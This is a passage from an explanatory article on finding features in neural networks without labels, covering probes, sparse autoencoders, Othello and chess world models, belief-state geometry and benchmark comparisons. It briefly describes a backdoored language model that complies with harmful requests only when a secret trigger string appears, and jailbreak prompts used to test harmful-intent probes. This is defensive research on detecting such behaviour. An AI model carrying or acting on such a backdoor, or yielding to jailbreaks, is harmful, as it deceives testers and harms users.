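# Finding features in neural networks without labels or triggering inputs

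## What would it mean to find a feature that nobody has labelled or triggered?

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network detects, how it stores them, and how they affect its output. Much of this work starts from a property the researcher already has in mind. For example, a researcher might collect sentences that mention dogs and sentences that don't, then look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that distinguishes the two groups. But a network can also learn to detect properties that nobody thought to look for, and its developers can deliberately or accidentally train in a behaviour that doesn't appear on any input a tester tries. Whether anyone can find such properties and behaviours depends on what the researcher lacks (labels, triggering inputs or both) and on what counts as finding them.

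### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through many arithmetic operations. A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its *weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input.

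Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the layers share information through the *residual stream*, one long list of numbers per token. The list begins as the token's embedding, a learned set of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in, so after layer $\ell$ the list is a running sum:

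$$h_\ell = x_{\text{embed}} + \Delta h_1 + \Delta h_2 + \dots + \Delta h_\ell$$

For a sense of scale, Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers to represent each token.

Nothing in the residual stream's design favours giving each entry in the list its own meaning, such as "French" for entry 17 and "anger" for entry 18. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, every entry would change but the model would behave identically. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is also a list of 4,096 numbers, and its dot product with an activation (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the activation points that way.

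A *feature* is a property that the network represents and uses, and the usual model gives each feature its own direction $w_i$. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx f_1(x)\,w_1 + f_2(x)\,w_2 + f_3(x)\,w_3 + \dots$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$, and is zero when the feature is absent. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, list the evidence for it, including the well-known result that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands on "queen". It remains a hypothesis, and nearly every tool below leans on it.

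But a space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents many more properties than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, the network uses directions that are almost perpendicular, and the number of those that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other feature that overlaps with it.

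*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Replacing the negative readings with zero gives the exact strengths of all three features, even though the plane has only two dimensions. But if all three are active at strength $t$, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can tell this case from one where no feature is active. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

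Some easy methods can't find every feature if the features outnumber the dimensions. For example, principal component analysis, the standard technique for extracting the directions along which data vary most, returns at most one direction per dimension.

### How a probe and a sparse autoencoder work

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model represents the truth of the statements it processes. The analyst writes a set of statements, gives each one a *label* of true or false, runs the model on them and saves the activation vector $h$ for each. The analyst then fits a *linear probe* by finding a direction $w$ for which the dot product $w \cdot h$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

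Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for tools of this kind, include two standard recipes. The simpler one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{positive}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{\text{negative}} h$$

Logistic regression instead turns the dot product into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$, and adjusts $w$ step by step to minimise the average of

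$$-\,y\log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where the label $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The penalty is near zero when the probe is confidently right and grows without limit as it becomes confidently wrong.

The two recipes can return different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 language models, explains how. Suppose another feature, unrelated to truth, also varies in the data, and its direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from that feature's direction because doing so separates the examples more cleanly. In the difference of means, the other feature averages out, so $w$ stays on the truth direction.

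They tested which direction the model uses by *steering*, here adding the direction to the activations and watching the output. They fitted the probes to statements about cities and ran the test on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly disappeared (0.55 against 0.58). So a probe can be accurate even when the model itself hardly uses the probe's direction.

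Nobody can fit a probe for a property they haven't thought of. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does away with labels. It needs only activations from unlabelled text, as the researchers behind *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed when the method was new to language models. An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of *latents*, usually far longer than $h$ itself:

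$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation, with one direction $d_i$ for each latent:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to minimise the average, over a great many activations, of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

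The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, which encourages the SAE to use few of them, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate. The hope is that if the network builds each activation from a few features out of a large stock, the directions that reconstruct activations with the smallest penalty will be those of the features.

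This formula comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent, found without any label for bridges, responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. However, about 65% of the latents in that SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

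Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE's latents match features. Shi and colleagues review an experiment that planted 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space of artificial activations and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two popular designs explained about two thirds of the variance but came within about 37 degrees of only three planted directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the planted directions in the same setting. A real language model has no list of planted directions to check against, so researchers can't use this test to tell whether a latent matches a feature.

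### Four situations behind one question

An *unwritten variable* is missing from the text but fully present in the activations. For example, a transformer can learn from lists of chess moves that never show the board. The moves determine the position, and the position helps to predict the next legal move. Every game activates this variable, and an analyst who knows the rules can work out the position after each move to produce as many labels as a probe needs.

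A feature can lack a label even when many inputs trigger it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines. The answer might be surprise, a familiar concept that appears in many headlines but that the researcher had no reason to label beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful here, for finding candidates that nobody could have specified. That seems right, but finding that a concept predicts clicks is a discovery about headlines, and it doesn't show whether the language model uses the concept for anything.

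Finding a feature is much harder when none of the analyst's inputs activates it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examines a language model that complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret string. Such a hidden behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the string is its *trigger*. An analyst who doesn't have the string can run the model on millions of ordinary prompts without ever activating the feature.

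The weighted sum from earlier shows why lacking a triggering input is a different kind of problem from lacking labels. If feature $k$ has strength $f_k(x) = 0$ on every available input, the term $f_k(x)\,w_k$ drops out of every activation, and any choice of the direction $w_k$ would fit the data equally well. The direction is not *identifiable* from those activations, meaning that they don't determine it uniquely. More prompts of the same sort don't help, and neither do labels. Real networks may not follow the formula exactly, and an input close to the trigger might activate the feature weakly, but an analyst can hardly count on that. Training on the trigger still changed the weights, and that change remains whether or not anyone ever types the trigger.

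Finally, a feature can lack a human name even when we have examples that activate it. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reported that many concepts human players use could be read from its activations, even though it had never seen a human game. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted concepts that were present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games, and showed four leading grandmasters example positions for each. Afterwards the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, although nobody had a name for the concepts they had learned. The superposition researchers similarly declined to define features as properties that humans understand, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical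 structure that chemists have not yet recognised.

### Four achievements, and what each tool needs

"Finding" a feature is also ambiguous. At minimum, it means having the feature's direction. The Golden Gate Bridge latent started as number 31,164,353 in a list, and the training that produced it attached no meaning to that number.

Naming the latent was a separate step. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most strongly, and had another language model score how well those texts matched the proposed description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that aims to produce the description directly. One copy of a model is trained to turn an activation into text, another is trained to turn the text back into the activation, and the pair is rewarded for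 accurate reconstruction. The text is easy to read but sometimes wrong in its details. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

Noticing when a feature is in use means telling, on a new input, that the feature is active and that it is affecting the output. A high reading along the direction shows only that the feature is active. Showing that it affects the output takes an experiment such as steering. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale, from "some method can read this property from the activations" to an account that predicts the network's behaviour in new cases. They warn against treating success at one step as evidence for another.

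Recovering the trigger means producing the input that switches the feature on. An analyst can succeed at every other part of finding a feature without doing this. For the backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan had a direction that clearly separated triggered prompts from the rest. They could have raised an alarm as soon as someone used the string, and still been unable to write the string down in advance. An analyst who starts with the string but not the direction has a much easier task, because they can generate triggered prompts, label them and fit a probe.

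The tools differ in what they require. Those that work on activations also need someone to run the model and record its internal numbers.

| Tool | Labels | Inputs that activate the feature | Also needed | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | – | A direction for a property with a name |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, in its training data | A very large set of activations | Many directions without names |
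| Natural language autoencoder | No | Yes, in the text under study | Two more copies of the model to train | A description, possibly wrong in places |
| Weight difference | No | No | Weights of the model and its base model | Directions without names, ranked by size of change |
| Weights alone | No | No | Weights of the model | Directions without names |

The weight-difference row is Zhong and Raghunathan's method for a model that has been *fine-tuned*, or trained further on narrower data. They subtract the weights of the *base model*, the version from before that training, from the fine-tuned model's weights and extract the directions in which the difference is largest. This step uses no inputs, but ordinary prompts are needed later to establish what a normal reading looks like. The method also requires the base model. When they tried the same analysis on the fine-tuned model's weights alone,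 it detected every triggered prompt in some models and did little better than chance in others.

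## Can a tool recover a variable that the model was never shown?

Board games suit this question because researchers know the actual board position. If a network trained only on lists of moves seems to represent that position, researchers can check the representation against the board, square by square.

### Reading the board with labelled probes

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you have to replay the game to know what is on a square.

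Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, 512 numbers per token, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to (the four centre squares are full from the start). Its embeddings started out random, so the model had no built-in information that square C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when all games with one of the four possible opening moves were removed from the training data.

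"Emergent World Representations" tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, using labels from a simple program. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, compared with about 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7%, but barely helped on the random network. The paper concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

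Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a different answer by changing the labels. Because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with at most 75% for black, white and empty.

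A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $p$ be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then the disc's colour is

$$c = m \cdot p$$

where +1 means black. If a network stores $m$ and $p$ along two directions, a linear probe can read either of them, but no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product for itself. So the first linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled a slightly different variable from the one the model stores. Labels help only if someone guesses the right thing to label.

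Accurate probes don't show that the model uses the board, so both teams also edited it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe reported a changed square. Nanda and colleagues could do it with one addition at each layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

where $d$ is the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the unedited model made 2.72 such errors on average, and flipping the disc's direction cut this to 0.10. Erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty" cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

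The test I find most convincing is by Li and colleagues, who edited the board into positions that no legal game can reach. The model can't have learned the right predictions for these positions from its training games, yet its predictions still matched the edited board, with 0.06 errors on average instead of 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable. They suspect that simpler shortcuts work once few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

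### Taking the labels away

Othello-GPT is a good test for sparse autoencoders because its activations represent the board linearly, the model uses that representation, and there is a list of directions to recover.

An early attempt in 2024 had discouraging results. One researcher trained a new Othello model and an SAE with 1,024 latents. Labelled probes could detect 180 combinations of square and state (60 squares, each mine, yours or empty). Only 9 of the 180 had a single latent that detected them well, meaning that it scored a random position with the property higher than a random position without it more than 90% of the time. All 9 were for empty squares, which can be detected without keeping track of flipped discs. Training the SAE on earlier layers and giving its encoder and decoder separate weights raised the count to 33.

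In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried this on a much larger scale. They built more than 500 SAEs for Othello-GPT and as many for a chess model with the same architecture, trained on the written moves of 16 million human games. They measured success in two ways.

Both measures start from a set $G$ of yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. Each latent becomes a yes-or-no detector, which is on when the latent exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum:

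$$\phi_{i,t}(h) = 1 \ \text{ if } f_i(h) > t\, f_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A detector's *precision* $P$ is the share of its firings that are correct, and its *recall* $R$ is the share of the property's occurrences that it detects. The F1 score combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

*Coverage* takes the best single latent for each property and averages the scores:

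$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

*Board reconstruction* lets latents work together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers gave each latent the name of every property that it detected with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent with that name was on:

$$\hat b_g(h) = 1 \ \text{ if } \phi_{i,t}(h)=1 \text{ for some latent } i \text{ named } g, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

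The score is the average F1 between the predicted board $\hat b$ and the true board $b$ over the set $D$ of test positions:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{h \in D} F_1\big(\hat b(h);\, b(h)\big)$$

For both measures, they tried a range of thresholds $t$ and kept the best result.

| Karvonen and colleagues' best scores | SAE, network with random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
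| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs did far better on trained networks than on random ones, so they picked up something the networks had learned. This does not explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage.

Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and five latents each fire on a different 200 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33, so coverage for this property is 0.33. Reconstruction is correct on all 1,000 positions, because the knight is predicted to be present when any of the five latents fires. The SAE has captured the information but split it across five latents, while the researcher's list treats it as one property.

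The model may split it up that way too. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the true board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern of several squares that makes a move legal, such as an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own along a diagonal. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the probability of the move about twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did. A latent that matched such a pattern would have high precision for all three squares but low recall for each, so it would lower the coverage score even if it described the model correctly.

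The Othello coverage figure is also somewhat doubtful. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the scoring code ignores the 64 properties for blank squares but still divides by all 192, which caps coverage at 128/192, or 0.67. If the 0.52 came from that code, the average over the 128 scored properties would be 0.78. But the linear probe's 0.99 is above the cap, so at least that score must come from a different calculation. The gap between SAEs and probes on Othello coverage may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

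### Where the labels came back in

Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs without labels, but they needed the true board to name and score the latents and to tell better SAEs from worse ones. SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better than SAEs with 4,096 on the usual label-free measures, but they did better on coverage and board reconstruction. The scores in the table are the best from hundreds of SAEs, and someone without the board couldn't have identified which SAEs those were.

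In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The unsupervised procedure uses no matched pairs. It first learns a map whose output a second network can't distinguish from the target model's activations, then refines the map using the closest matches. The results are good evidence that different models learn similar representations, but a map between two models doesn't reveal which direction represents which square, or whether a square is occupied. They also compared the final layers, where the models may look alike only because they are about to predict the same legal moves.

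Cao and colleagues tried to detect something else without labels, namely whether a move in the list breaks the rules. They measured how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

and compared it with the usual distance at that point in legal games. The steps after an illegal move tend to be shorter than normal. Their score, which compares the steps just before and just after a move, ranked a random illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the distance between SAE latents instead raised this to 75% for the best of eight SAE designs, though they needed labelled violations to learn which design was best. A labelled linear probe managed 94%. The unlabelled signal is real but would raise a lot of false alarms.

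The model Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences without annotations of what each stretch does. Researchers trained an SAE on its activations and found latents that matched biologists' annotations, including latents for exons (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps before making a protein) and introns (the parts it cuts out). As with the board, the annotations already existed, and without them it would have been much harder to tell what the latents meant.

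### Variables that the model can only guess

In Othello, the moves fully determine the board position. Often, though, the inputs only make some values of a hidden variable more likely than others, and the best a model can do is track the probabilities.

A *hidden Markov model* is a simple source of such data. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can hold a *belief state*, which is a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of each hidden state. After token $x$, the belief becomes

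$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $i,j$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving to state $j$ when starting from state $i$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit forever. At first, the observer gives each of the three places in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So the observer now believes with probability 2/3 that a random digit comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also 1, it must have been the random digit, and the observer knows that a 0 follows.

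With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the middle for complete ignorance. With more states, the triangle becomes a *simplex*, its equivalent in higher dimensions.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on tokens from a three-state process. An observer's possible beliefs about the current state can be plotted as points in a triangle, and for this process they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers computed the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the model's 64-dimensional activations to those beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's output, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map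 sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token, but the model still represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where $R^2$ is the share of variation explained) and followed differences in the next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2$ = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, so an analyst who looked at one layer at a time would have missed them, even with labels.

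This method still needed labels, because the researchers supplied the correct belief for each activation. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find the same kind of structure without labels. The method trains an SAE and groups latents whose decoder directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. It then fits a simplex around each group's contribution to the activations, choosing the number of corners beyond which the fit improves little. A point's position in the simplex is a set of weights on the corners, which might be the model's belief.

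Levinson tested this on a small transformer trained on five independent hidden processes, with each token combining one symbol from each process. The method found a separate group for each process. A linear map from each group predicted the correct beliefs with an average $R^2$ of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89, which is decent given that the processes were mixed together in every token. However, these figures come from the best of many settings, and Levinson used the correct beliefs to match groups to processes.

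The next test used Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model from Google for which nobody has a list of correct beliefs. The search produced 13 candidate groups of latents, most of them with three corners. A group can fill out a triangle without representing any belief if each latent covers its own part of the triangle. So Levinson checked whether the weights on the corners predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior.

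For comparison, Levinson assembled random groups of latents, three of which looked enough like simplices to go through the same test. According to the text and the rows of the results table, none of the three passed, but according to the table's caption, one did. Even if none passed, three is a small sample. If random groups were as likely to pass as the others, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three random ones would fail about 29% of the time.

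Steering was also inconclusive. In the most promising group, the corners seemed to stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. Pushing the activations towards a corner scored 0.42 for producing text of the intended kind, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says confirming it would require datasets where the hidden variable's value is known.

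Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, built such a dataset by steering a language model as it wrote ordinary text. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, chosen by a hidden Markov chain whose states formed a ring. At each token, the chain had a 95% chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it any information about the steering.

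A labelled linear probe on the new model predicted the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its top guess was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the steered writer fully, and 12.5% for random guessing. Much of the probe's performance came from recognising the eight directions, because a model trained on text where the steering jumped between directions at random still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents.

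The ring was harder to see. Jerpelea averaged the model's activations for each of the eight directions and applied principal component analysis to the averages. At first the eight points formed a neat ring in the right order, but this might only have reflected the previous direction, which was always a neighbour of the current one. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two leading components. Jerpelea found it again by searching for a plane where the points lie on a circle in the known order. That circle explained 38% of the variation among the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Someone who didn't already know about the ring would have had little reason to run this search.

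## What do labels buy, and when do they stop helping?

A board position is an unusually well-defined concept to look for in a network. Researchers have also compared labelled probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary language models, using less well-defined concepts, such as whether a prompt asks for help with something harmful. The labelled probes usually do better there too, but how much better depends a lot on whether the people using the SAE also have labels.

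### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

AxBench measures how well a tool detects a concept that someone has already put into words. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some with the concept and some without. They read activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

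They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, they had a language model judge whether the output was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept, then combined the three marks into a score from 0 to 2.

| Method | What the labels do | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
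|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Set the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Set the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, best latent on the training texts | Choose the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model | Set the weight of each word | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent matched by its description | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component analysis | Nothing | 0.652 | 0.105 |

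The two SAE rows use the same SAE. In the unlabelled version, the researchers used the latent whose description had supplied the concept. In the labelled version, they tried every latent on the labelled training texts and kept the best, which closed about nine tenths of the gap between the SAE and the linear probe. So for most concepts the SAE contained a decent detector, but the published descriptions led to the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

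AxBench has two weaknesses as a test of what SAEs can find. All 500 concepts came from an SAE's own list, so the benchmark can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed. And a classifier that counted words, without using the model, scored 0.914, so many texts must have contained words that identified the concept.

Half of the test texts contained the concept, whereas most concepts are rare in real text. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it, and measured F1 again. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for the unlabelled SAE, from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis, and from 0.908 to 0.728 for the linear probe. The SAE did worst at this layer, but its F1 was no higher than 0.322 at any of the other three.

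Some of this fall would happen to any detector. One that fires on 90% of texts with the concept and 5% of texts without it has an F1 of 0.92 when half the texts contain the concept, but only 0.26 when 1% do, because most of its firings are then false alarms. But even when half the texts were positive, the unlabelled SAE's average F1 of 0.702 was barely better than the 0.667 a detector would get by marking every text as positive, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

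The methods rank differently on steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the unlabelled SAE, and asking for the concept in the prompt beat all of them, with a score of 0.894. This fits the earlier finding that a direction can separate true statements from false ones without much affecting the model's output. Choosing the latent with labels didn't improve steering either, presumably because labels identify the latent that detects the concept rather than the one that produces it.

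SAEs have since improved at steering. On Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard, an SAE with filtered latents scores 0.546 and 0.470 at the two Gemma-2-9B layers, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the original SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brings SAEs close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark. It uses a supervised procedure to select and describe the latents, so labels account for part of that success.

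### Scarce labels, wrong labels and unfamiliar data

Unsurprisingly, a probe does well with 144 clean examples of the concept it has to detect. SAEs might have an advantage when labels are scarce or unreliable, because choosing among a few meaningful latents should be easier than fitting thousands of raw numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another.

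For each dataset, they ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between positive and negative examples,

$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{positive}} f_i(h) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{\text{negative}} f_i(h)\right|$$

and fitted a logistic regression on the top 16 or the top 128. They then imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods on the raw activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data (examples set aside for this choice). If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the score on fresh test data.

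With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement on average. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data can't be trusted in that case, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage. They had chosen the layer where the ordinary methods did best, which slightly favors those methods, but they got similar results with Llama-3.1-8B.

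Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token of each text. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also combine information across tokens.

A probe also has to work on data that differ from its training set. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It was closer to a latent for the two English words than for the concept of a living room. Across the eight datasets with shifted test data, the SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

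Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a practically useful concept, harmful intent, which means that the user wants something harmful, whether or not the model complies. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect it. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets and with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked only for an innocuous transformation of it. The linear probe did surprisingly well, and the SAE probes did worse. The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little chat, so they trained them further on the model's own conversations. The SAE probes improved but still didn't match the linear probe. After this study and several parallel negative results,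 the team moved much of its effort away from SAEs.

Labelled probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for a representation of whether a question is answerable. On a standard set of questions about short passages, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best single latents about 80%. The same probes and latents did well on another kind of unanswerable question, equations with an undefined variable. But on questions about the age of a person who might or might not be a celebrity, the linear probe did badly and a few of the latents did better.

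The SAE contained good latents for several of these other datasets, but selecting latents with labels from the passage questions didn't find them. Combining more latents improved accuracy on the original questions but not on the new ones. So labels help to find a latent that works on data like the labelled data, which may not be the latent the analyst needs.

### Why the SAE loses

An SAE splits each activation into its reconstruction $\hat h$ and an error $e = h - \hat h$. If $w$ is the direction of a labelled probe, the probe's reading splits the same way:

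$$w \cdot h \;=\; w \cdot c \;+\; \sum_i f_i(h)\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot e$$

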